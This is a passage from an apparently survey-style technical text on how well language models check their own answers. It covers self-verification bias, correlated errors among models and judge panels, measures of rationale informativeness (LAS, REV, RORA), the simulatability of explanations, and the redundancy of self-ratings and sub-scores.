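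A lenient verifier accepts everybody's mistakes, so these figures don't show that models are especially blind to their own. To test this, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer that any of them had given, without saying which model it came from. This produced 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers. They then fitted a logistic regression of this form:

log-odds(verifier accepts) = verifier + answerer + dataset + own answer + variation between questions and answers

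The verifier term accounts for lenient verifiers, and the answerer term accounts for models whose errors are unusually persuasive. The "own answer" term measures a verifier's extra tendency to accept its own errors.

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than another model's, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier had a 60% chance of accepting another model's error on some question, its chance of accepting its own error would be 78% at an odds ratio of 2.32 and 93% at 8.53.

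Some of this is almost unavoidable, because a model gives an answer it finds plausible, whereas it might have answered differently on a question that another model got wrong. A model might also favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. To check this, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge afresh 1,200 answers, half of which were right. The last two columns show how much more often each model accepted its own answers than other models', in percentage points after adjustment.

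| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Average | | 17.6 | 10.5 |

More than half of the models' preference for their own wrong answers also appears for their own right answers. The difference between the two averages is 7.1 points, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 12.0. This difference matters most for the value of a self-check, because the gap between how often a model accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones shrinks by that amount when the answers are its own. The difference comes from three of the six models. For the other three, Qwen3-VL, MedGemma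 and Phi-4, it was close to zero or negative, so MedGemma's high odds ratio may mostly reflect a general preference for its own answers.

### Solving again or testing one detail

A model can repeat its error even when it can't see the answer it is checking. Jin and colleagues had models solve each question again without seeing their original answer. In 79.0% of the cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. They scored 1,503 of these new answers for correctness, and 8.3% were right. Some repetition is expected because the same weights receive the same image and question.

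Marking the relevant part of the image did not clearly improve the models' judgements either. When Jin and colleagues swapped the image for a similar one, the models still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70% of the right ones.

Telling the models a fact that settled the question did help. In one experiment, five of them judged statements about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when told the coordinate that decided the question, and 44% when told the other coordinate.

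The remedy, MirageCheck, is meant to make the model find such a fact itself. It applies only to answers the model has accepted. Suppose the model's answer is that a shadow is in the left lung.

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and says "right lung".
2. It turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question, such as which side the shadow is on. It does not see the image in this step.
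3. A fresh run sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. Another run sees the observation and both answers in random order, and picks the answer that fits better. If this is not the original answer, MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance.

The method uses the other answer to choose what to look for and does not count it as a vote. In an early version, the test withdrew 23.9% of the false acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. On one dataset, PMC-VQA, the stricter full method lowered the share of wrong answers accepted from 72.5% to 40.3%, but raised the share of right answers rejected from 14.8% to 31.4%. Rejecting an answer whenever the second attempt differed lowered the share of wrong answers accepted only to 64.9%.

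The size of the overall improvement is unclear. MirageCheck's false acceptance rate is 39.5% when the published results are averaged by dataset and 44.8% when they are averaged by model, though both averages cover the same 30 combinations and should match. Either way, MirageCheck rejects roughly 20 more of every 100 right answers than an ordinary self-check does. In a related experiment, 41% of the models' first answers were right. At that accuracy, about 45% of the answers that pass an ordinary self-check would be right, compared with 50% to 52% of those that pass MirageCheck.

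MirageCheck took about nine model calls per answer on the two datasets where Jin and colleagues counted them, and it did not improve balanced accuracy on the hardest dataset, MedXpert-QA. When they fed the verdicts back to the models for five rounds of revision, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-checks. MirageCheck prevented this drop but did not improve accuracy, which stayed at 41.3%.

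### Stronger models and mathematical proofs

These figures probably do not apply to large models or to text. Most of the medical models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and even when told the coordinate that settled a question, they got only 60% of their readable verdicts right. In a separate comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on general images than on medical ones. However, the own-error test works for any set of models that can judge each other's answers.

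In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied three stronger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models wrote proofs for recent olympiad problems, and human experts graded all 1,860 steps. Each model then graded the steps in its own proofs and in those of the other two. Across all the proofs, balanced accuracy was 86.5% for GPT-5, 83.4% for Gemini and 70.6% for Claude.

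Gemini and GPT-5 both missed errors most often in Gemini's proofs and found Claude's errors easiest. Gemini's difficulty with its own proofs resembles the medical result, but its errors were probably just harder to spot. The answerer term in the VeriMap regression is meant to remove such differences, which a comparison of each model's self-checks alone would confuse with blindness to one's own mistakes. Gemini did accept more of its own correct steps (92.9%) than of GPT-5's (85.1%).

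Pandit and colleagues also found that on most problems, models graded a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had solved correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But the comparison sets a low bar, because a verifier that accepted every step would match the share of steps the model got right.

Newer models still miss many faults in proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which also judged whether the verifier's reasons were sound, the best model scored only 55.8% on rejecting invalid proofs. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open mathematical problems, reports more false acceptances when one model both wrote and checked proofs, even in separate calls. The team noticed this during development and did not run a controlled comparison, but it led them to make the checking stage more independent.

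### Is another model more independent?

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

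Models from the same company shared more errors, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models and found the same trend after excluding pairs from the same developer.

Shared errors distort the scores that models give one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers without an answer key. Even among models of equal accuracy, judges gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

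Question difficulty could explain part of this overlap. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) warns that pooling easy and hard questions creates a correlation even when errors on each question are independent. Suppose two models each miss 2% of 500 easy questions and 50% of 500 hard ones, with independent errors within each group. Over all 1,000 questions, their errors correlate at 0.30.

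In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data, adjusting for the estimated difficulty of each answer option. The excess correlation shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs of models. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share looks like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, almost no excess correlation remained, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement.

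It makes little difference why the checker fails on the same questions as the answerer, unless the user's baseline already includes question difficulty. The checker misses the errors either way.

### Panels of models

Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. When n judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors correlate at ρ, the average of their votes is only as precise as the average of this many independent votes:

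effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained little of the gap between nine votes and 2.18.

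The panel's agreement still gave some information. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Since the majority was right on 72.0% of all items, it must have been right on about 63% of the rest. But nine independent judges as accurate as these models would have been right on nearly all the unanimous items.

A panel with few effective votes may or may not beat its best member. Kohli's panel matched its best judge on one dataset and did worse than that judge on two others. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, a panel of 21 judges had only about 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed each judge alone.

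Correlations between pairs of models also don't show how often every model fails at once, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) explains. On the mathematics test MATH-500, all 17 models were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, so no rule for choosing among their answers could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy. A majority vote can still be wrong when some of the models are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

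### Independence or accuracy?

A checker from another company may make errors that are less correlated with the answerer's, but it may also make more of them. Suppose an answerer and a checker from the same company each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both would then accept 9.8% of false claims. Using a checker from another company with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.26 would lower this to 8.2%. If that checker instead accepted 25% of false claims, the figure would be 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit.

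Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. They tested pairs of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states and predict whether a claim is true. Pairing probes from different model families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both probes accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Before choosing a checker because it comes from another company, a developer should therefore compare how many of the answerer's errors each candidate catches and how many right answers it rejects.

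This comparison needs answers whose correctness is known. Without them, Gorbett and colleagues can still detect some shared errors by asking models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. The test misses the error if both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are then consistent. Finding few contradictions is therefore weak evidence that the models' errors are independent, especially if the models were trained to answer opposite claims consistently.

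## Does a rationale tell more than the answer it supports?

Almost every rationale contains the answer it supports, so a rationale can look informative just because a reader can find the answer in it. The extreme case is the earlier empty rationale that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. If researchers rate rationales by how often a reader can recover the answer, this one gets a perfect score, but it adds nothing for someone who already has the question and the answer.

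Human rationales give away the answer too. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to guess the answer from the explanation alone. It guessed correctly for about 85% of people's explanations of commonsense questions, and for about 97% of their explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. Good explanations usually state their conclusion, but this makes ratings hard to interpret. When crowd workers rated explanations on a five-point scale, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

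### Three ways to discount the answer

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers proposed three measures meant to discount any part of a rationale that repeats the answer. All three use small language models as readers, mostly versions of T5 with under a billion parameters, so their scores may not carry over to current models.

The first is leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS. Simulatability is how well an observer, called the simulator, can predict a model's output. The simulator predicts the model's answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Hase and colleagues then calculate, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, how much adding the explanation to the question raises the simulator's accuracy. LAS is the plain average of the two gains:

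LAS = ½ (gain for non-leaking explanations + gain for leaking explanations)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak, and they raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 100%. The other 100 lower it from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 26 points, but LAS is only 10 because it weights the two groups equally.

This adjustment can reverse a ranking. On commonsense questions, one model's explanations let the simulator predict 92.3% of its answers, compared with 90.1% for human explanations. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations.

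However, LAS still rewards leaking. In the example, the leaking explanations would contribute a gain of 30 points even if they were all empty. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group has no members and LAS is undefined. If the simulator fails to recover the answer from 10 of 1,000 empty explanations, those 10 determine half of the score.

The second measure, REV, compares a rationale directly with an empty one. Chen and colleagues train two evaluators on correct answers and human rationales. One sees only the empty rationale b, and the other sees both b and the real rationale r. If g′ and g are the probabilities they give to the answer y, the score is:

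REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

The average of this quantity over many examples estimates how much usable information the rationale adds to an empty rationale. The following example uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Rationale for "refrigerator" | g′, from the empty rationale | g, from both | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold slows the growth of mould, and a refrigerator is cold | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
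| Mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Mushrooms stay fresh in the soil where they grow | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 |

The first evaluator is unsure even though the empty rationale contains the answer, since it still has to identify which words in the sentence are the answer. A rationale that repeats those words could help it do so, which may be why some nearly empty rationales score above zero. For example, "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept" scored 0.34, slightly more than the 0.32 for a rationale that described a space shuttle as a vehicle specially designed to travel to space.

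The third measure, RORA, tries to remove the answer from the rationale. Jiang and colleagues do this in three steps.

1. They train a very simple model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and find the words it relies on. A model this simple is unlikely to follow an argument, so these words are probably the ones that leak the answer.
2. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, while the correct answer stays the same. The leaking words then no longer indicate which answer is correct.
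3. They train the evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty if it works better on some than on others. This pushes it to ignore the leaking words.

RORA is the improvement in the evaluator's log-probability for the answer over an evaluator that sees only the question.

### How the measures treat empty rationales

Jiang and colleagues compared the three measures on StrategyQA's yes/no questions and ECQA's five-option questions. Scores in different columns are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a column.

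| Rationale | StrategyQA: LAS | REV | RORA | ECQA: LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.365 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
| The same, plus "The answer is ..." | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.373 | 0.271 | 1.33 |
| Empty | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.425 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
| Only "The answer is ..." | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.506 | −0.010 | 0.025 |

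LAS scores empty rationales above human ones on both ECQA and StrategyQA. REV works well on ECQA, where it gives the empty rationale a score close to zero, but fails on StrategyQA, where it gives the highest score to a rationale that states the answer outright. A rationale that only restated the question had a REV of 0.436, higher than the human rationales on either dataset. The evaluators are not given the question, so restating it adds information.

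Of the three, only RORA ranks both kinds of human rationale above both kinds of uninformative rationale in each test. But it does not remove the leak completely, since the empty rationale still gets 37% of the human score on StrategyQA and 25% on ECQA. With a stronger evaluator, the StrategyQA figure fell to 7%.

RORA also uses a weaker baseline than REV, because its comparison evaluator is given the question but not the answer. A high score means the facts in the rationale would help a reader work out the answer. This is a reasonable test of an explanation, but it doesn't show that the rationale adds anything for a reader who already has the answer.

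### The answer, its correctness and the model's behaviour

All three measures concern the answer that the rationale supports. Users more often want to know whether that answer is correct, or what the model will do in another case.

Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in a 62-year-old man and gives his age as the reason. A reader can infer the diagnosis from the rationale, and might also infer that the model would give a different diagnosis for a 40-year-old man with the same symptoms, but neither inference shows that the diagnosis is right. In mathematics, a model might guess an answer and then write a valid proof of it. The proof shows that the answer is correct, but it may be a poor guide to what the model will guess when the numbers change.

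### Predicting answers to a changed question

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether models' explanations help predict their behaviour. The test cases were descriptions of people from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes and income, plus moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made a yes/no judgement about each case and explained their judgement. Five other models then predicted how each of the eighteen would judge a similar case from the same dataset that differed in one or two features.

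The predictors made each prediction with and without the explanation. Both times, they saw the first case, the model's answer to it and the new case, so the baseline already includes the original answer. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors get 700 of 1,000 cases right without explanations and 790 with them, the explanations removed 90 of the 300 errors, a normalised gain of 30%. In the study, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. It varied by subject, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

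For Qwen3-32B, the explanations removed 35.6% of the prediction errors. Even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have removed only 77.8%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question.

In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men despite that principle.

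The models' own explanations were only slightly better guides than those of other models that had given the same answer, even though the other models came from different families.

| Family of the model that answered | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
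| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The differences, from 1.7 to 4.3 points, are all statistically significant, and the study presents them as evidence of self-knowledge. But another model's explanation provides 88% to 95% of the benefit. So most of what these explanations add to the answer is a plausible reason for giving it, which another model can also supply. Someone who already had another model's explanation would probably gain only a little from the model's own.

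### What people gain

Human readers benefited much less in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). 28 volunteers saw a StrategyQA question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of the question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

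With 700 predictions in each phase, a rise of 2 points could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, although some of it may come from practice, since the explanations always came in the second phase. The volunteers' comments also show that an explanation can mislead. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one volunteer changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after taking this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

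Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges. With explanations, the average gain was about 31 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But these judges, unlike the people, could decline to guess, which counted as an error. In one condition, the questions were changed by replacing words such as "all" with weaker or stronger ones. Explanations raised GPT-4.1's score for predicting GPT-4's answers to these questions from 32.9% to 56.3%. The share of questions on which it guessed rose from 39.2% to 66.1%, while its accuracy on those guesses barely changed, from 83.9% to 85.3%.

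Explanations may still have helped here, because GPT-4.1 guessed much more often with them and its guesses were about as accurate as without them. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its accuracy would have been about 63% without explanations and 73% with them, a gain of 10 points instead of 23. But if GPT-4.1 had been forced to guess, as the volunteers were, it might have done better than a coin toss, and the gain would then be even smaller.

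The kind of explanation matters too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer a second question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions, as a range across the three models.

| What GPT-5-mini saw about the first answer | Gain |
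|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The influential text, reworded fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |

Hong and Roth altered parts of the input and used the changes in the answer to identify one sentence in the passage. A copy of that sentence was more useful than an explanation written after the answer. Rewording the evidence fluently removed most of its usefulness.

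The reasoning often helped because it contained facts about the passage. In one case, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would give a date. The model's earlier reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. After reading this, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would not answer. A careful reader of the passage could have noticed this too. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, and about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on which model had written the reasoning.

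### Simulators that answer from task knowledge

A simulator that can solve the task itself may not need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models with up to 15 billion parameters acted as simulators, predicting the outputs of text classifiers on tasks such as judging film reviews or inferring people's professions from short biographies. Some simulators saw only the names of the categories. Others also saw examples of the classifier's decisions, explanations, or both. The explanations included influential words, concepts found inside the classifier, and rationales written by a separate model.

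The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always chose the correct category would have scored 50%. On several datasets, simulators given only the category names scored above 70%. To reach 70%, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The shared errors described earlier therefore raise a simulator's score even when it has never observed the classifier.

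Explanations added little. They brought small gains for three of the four simulators, but the pattern reversed for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. One method explained the category "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs against it. In the test that included this category, simulators averaged 71.2% with either method.

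Some evaluations hide the category names behind labels such as "Class_0", so that simulators cannot solve the task themselves. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues built one that only matched names to labels, for example "surgeon" to Class_0. It outperformed every real concept-based method they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier decides.

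A predictor that ignored the explanation would do equally well with and without it, so ignoring explanations can't account for the gain in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. It can make useful explanations look useless, which is a better reason to distrust negative results, including those of Poché and colleagues, who say they have not shown that simulators ignore the explanations. They found the clearest gains when the simulators had to separate similar emotions such as anger and annoyance, where task knowledge helps less.

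Explanations that leak the answer can't easily account for the positive result either, because the predictors already had the model's first answer, and the model's explanation could not state the answer to a case the model had not yet seen.

A more serious objection is that explanations might add less over a stronger baseline. The predictors saw only one earlier answer from each model, while many of the simulators in the study by Poché and colleagues saw several examples of the classifier's decisions. Someone who had seen a model's last 20 diagnoses might work out that it gives great weight to age, and then an explanation that mentions age would add little. The 11.0% to 36.5% therefore measures how much explanations help someone who has seen only one of the model's earlier answers.

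### Evidence of correctness or persuasion?

A rationale can fit a wrong answer as well as a right one. Chen and colleagues measured REV for reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA wrote before answering commonsense questions. Each model's scores were similar for right and wrong answers. The two models' average scores were also close, 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%.

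Another experiment with REV added noise to a T5 model's input to see how its rationales changed. Asked what is likely to happen after doing housework all day, the model first chose the correct option, "get tired", with a rationale that scored 1.36. With more noise, it chose "backache", and its rationale, that backache is a condition of being tired, scored 1.29. The score hardly changed because REV measures a rationale's support for whatever answer the model gave.

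The human ratings in these studies can't show whether people can tell good rationales from bad ones, because both Chen and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues told their raters that the answer might be wrong and that they should ignore this.

To test whether a rationale helps a judge recognize correct answers, researchers need to measure the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately. Suppose a judge who sees only the answers accepts 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With rationales, those rates rise to 90% and 60%.

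| | Answer only | Answer and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 448 of 640 | 576 of 640 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 144 of 360 | 216 of 360 |
| Judge's accuracy | 66.4% | 72.0% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 75.7% | 72.7% |
| AUROC of the verdict | 0.65 | 0.65 |

When the judge sees the rationales, its accuracy rises by nearly 6 points, but only because most answers are right and it accepts more answers, both right and wrong. It is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and an answer it accepts is less likely to be right than before. A reader who saw only the accuracy figure would wrongly conclude that the rationales had informed the judge, when they had only persuaded it to accept more answers.

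Model judges show signs of the same effect. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, judges who read a model's defence of its answer became more willing to accept wrong answers. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate, although they were predicting GPT-4's behaviour rather than judging whether it was right.

One result points the other way. Hong and Roth had language models predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, which a language model had also written. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, judges who had seen its explanation were 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to predict the same answer again. Hong and Roth suggest that explanations help to correct for wrong answers, but the judges may not have noticed the error, since they were predicting a reply to a different question. When GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.3 answered wrongly,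 explanations they wrote after answering changed how often the stronger judge predicted the same answer by at most 4 percentage points.

There is better evidence that reasoning written before an answer can reveal uncertainty. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, a model that read only DeepSeek's reasoning could use the alternatives considered there to predict whether DeepSeek's answer was correct. A defence written afterwards usually mentions only one answer, so it gives less evidence of uncertainty.

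A response's length is not a reliable substitute for reading it. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions and found no meaningful association between the length of a response and its correctness. But on the mathematics problems discussed earlier, length was a strong predictor of correctness.

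A direct test would give similar judges the same answers in three forms: alone, with an empty rationale, and with the model's own rationale. If the empty rationale raises acceptance as much as the real one, the judges are responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content. The test should also include questions the judges can't answer themselves, since a judge who knows the answer has little need for a rationale. Some judges should be able to look up the facts the rationale cites. For example, if a model answers that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, the claim that digging began in 1859 and took ten years is much better evidence once a judge has checked both facts.

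## Do further ratings from the same model add to the first?

A rating takes far fewer tokens than a rationale or a critique, so a user can easily ask for several. In the Suez Canal example, the difficulty rating may add information to the confidence rating, or both may reflect a single impression that the question is easy. The same uncertainty arises when a model gives an essay separate scores for accuracy, clarity and style.

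### Effort and ability as well as confidence

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) added six self-ratings to the usual confidence rating. They come from appraisal theory, a part of psychology that studies how people evaluate their situation. Three concern competence: the effort a task took, the model's understanding of it, and its ability to do it. The other three are pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. Twelve models did 38 tasks in eight areas such as coding, mathematics and science. After each response, the model gave the six ratings in random order and then its confidence, all on a scale from 1 to 10.

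Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the ratings one at a time and together. The table shows how much each approach raised the AUROC for predicting failure, compared with confidence alone. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many small decision trees.

| Models and tasks | Best single rating | All seven, random forest | All seven, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, standard tasks | 0.101 | 0.033 | 0.053 |
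| Open, standard tasks | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.107 |
| Commercial, hard tasks | 0.067 | 0.082 | 0.107 |
| Open, hard tasks | 0.089 | 0.147 | 0.169 |

The best single rating was usually effort or ability. Picking the best of seven after seeing the results inflates its gain slightly. With about 3,200 questions per model at each difficulty level, picking among seven equally good ratings would produce a gain of about 0.01.

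The joint results need more caution because the baseline was a logistic regression on confidence. Decision trees can fit curves that such a regression can't, so some of the gain may come from the method rather than the extra ratings. Averaging the seven ratings lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.12.

Nested logistic regressions avoid this problem. Adding the effort rating to confidence raised McFadden's R² by up to 0.14, and adding ability raised it by 0.115 for Claude on hard tasks. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance each added almost nothing. All six extra ratings together raised it by up to 0.17. For comparison, the informative report in the earlier 1,000-answer example raised it by 0.075.

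Further ratings can add a lot to stated confidence. But stated confidence is a weak baseline, and these regressions did not include token probability. The effort rating might also help only because it is a second noisy measure of the same impression. To test this, a researcher could ask the model for its confidence in seven different wordings and see whether those ratings add as much as the further ratings did.

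Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried better ways of asking for confidence, such as having the model list four guesses with a confidence for each. For GPT-5.2 mini, this gave an AUROC of 0.89, the same as its plain ability rating. For two open models, effort ratings still had much higher AUROCs (0.89 and 0.83) than any version of confidence. The competence ratings kept most of their predictive value after separate adjustments for text length and for outside ratings of task difficulty.

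Which rating best predicts failure depends on the task. Effort was most often the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability did better on recall tasks. This makes sense, since recalling the wrong year for the Suez Canal takes no more effort than recalling the right one.

In another experiment, models rated themselves before answering and could then abstain. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could abstain but gave no ratings, 32.2% of the answers it gave were right. This rose to 35.2% after it rated its confidence, 39.4% after it rated effort, and 41.5% after it rated confidence, effort and ability together. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy barely changed, from 52.5% to 53.2%.

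Better abstention can't explain all of these gains. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 44.4% to 53.4% with all three ratings. Given how well its abstentions matched the questions it failed when it had to answer everything, it would have reached only about 47% even if it had never withheld a right answer. The model probably also changed some of its answers when it considered the ratings.

### Five sub-scores that carry little more than one

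When a teacher likes an essay overall, that can raise its scores for grammar, structure and argument. Psychologists call this the halo effect. If a model grades this way, its scores for these qualities mostly repeat one judgement.

Suppose a model gives each essay five sub-scores. Every pair of sub-scores correlates at 0.9, and each sub-score correlates at 0.7 with a human grade. A regression of the human grade on k of them then has:

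R² = k × 0.7² / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.9)

One sub-score gives an R² of 0.49, two give 0.52, and all five give 0.53. If each pair of sub-scores correlated at only 0.5, all five would give 0.82. In a factor analysis, one underlying scale would account for 92% of the variance in the five sub-scores. The five are equivalent to 1.09 independent scores by the earlier formula for panels of judges.

The differences between sub-scores are also less reliable than the sub-scores themselves. Suppose 95% of the variance in each sub-score is reliable and the rest is random error. Subtracting one sub-score from another removes most of the reliable variance, because the two share it, but keeps the random error from both. Half of the variance in the difference is then random error, so a student whose style score is lower than their accuracy score may not be weaker in style.

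### Sub-scores from real graders

Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, analysed 3,041 student answers to 50 open-ended computer science questions. An instructor had graded each answer from 0 to 10, and three commercial models had scored it for coverage, reasoning and terminology. The sub-scores correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99. Coverage alone correlated with the instructor's grade at 0.78 to 0.80, or an R² of about 0.61 to 0.64. Predicting the grade from all three sub-scores also gave an R² of 0.61 to 0.64.

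Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²_j)

Here R²_j is the share of one sub-score's variance that the other sub-scores explain. For the model Qwen-flash, the coverage score had a VIF of 44.6, so the other two sub-scores explained about 98% of its variance.

Such overlap makes individual coefficients hard to interpret. DeepSeek's terminology score correlated with the human grade at 0.65, but its coefficient in the joint regression was slightly negative. A predictor can get a negative weight because the regression uses it to correct another predictor, as with Fair and Shiller's out-of-date forecasts, so the coefficient doesn't mean that good terminology lowered the grade.

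Because the instructor gave only one grade per answer, the regression can't show whether the terminology score measures terminology. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) had human scores for separate aspects of second-language writing. Overall scores from models that gave no other score correlated strongly with the human scores for each aspect, sometimes more strongly than scores from models asked to rate that aspect. A high correlation with a human style score is therefore weak evidence that a model has judged style.

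Few of the models' written comments in Zhao and colleagues' data supplied the diagnosis that the sub-scores lack. Only 5% to 7% pointed out a misconception, compared with 15% of the instructors' comments. For the worst answers, the instructors' share rose to 31.5%, while the models' stayed about the same. Some of the gap may come from the method, because Zhao and colleagues counted misconceptions by searching for words such as "incorrect", and the models' comments were less than half as long as the instructors'.

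### Is it a halo or a good essay?

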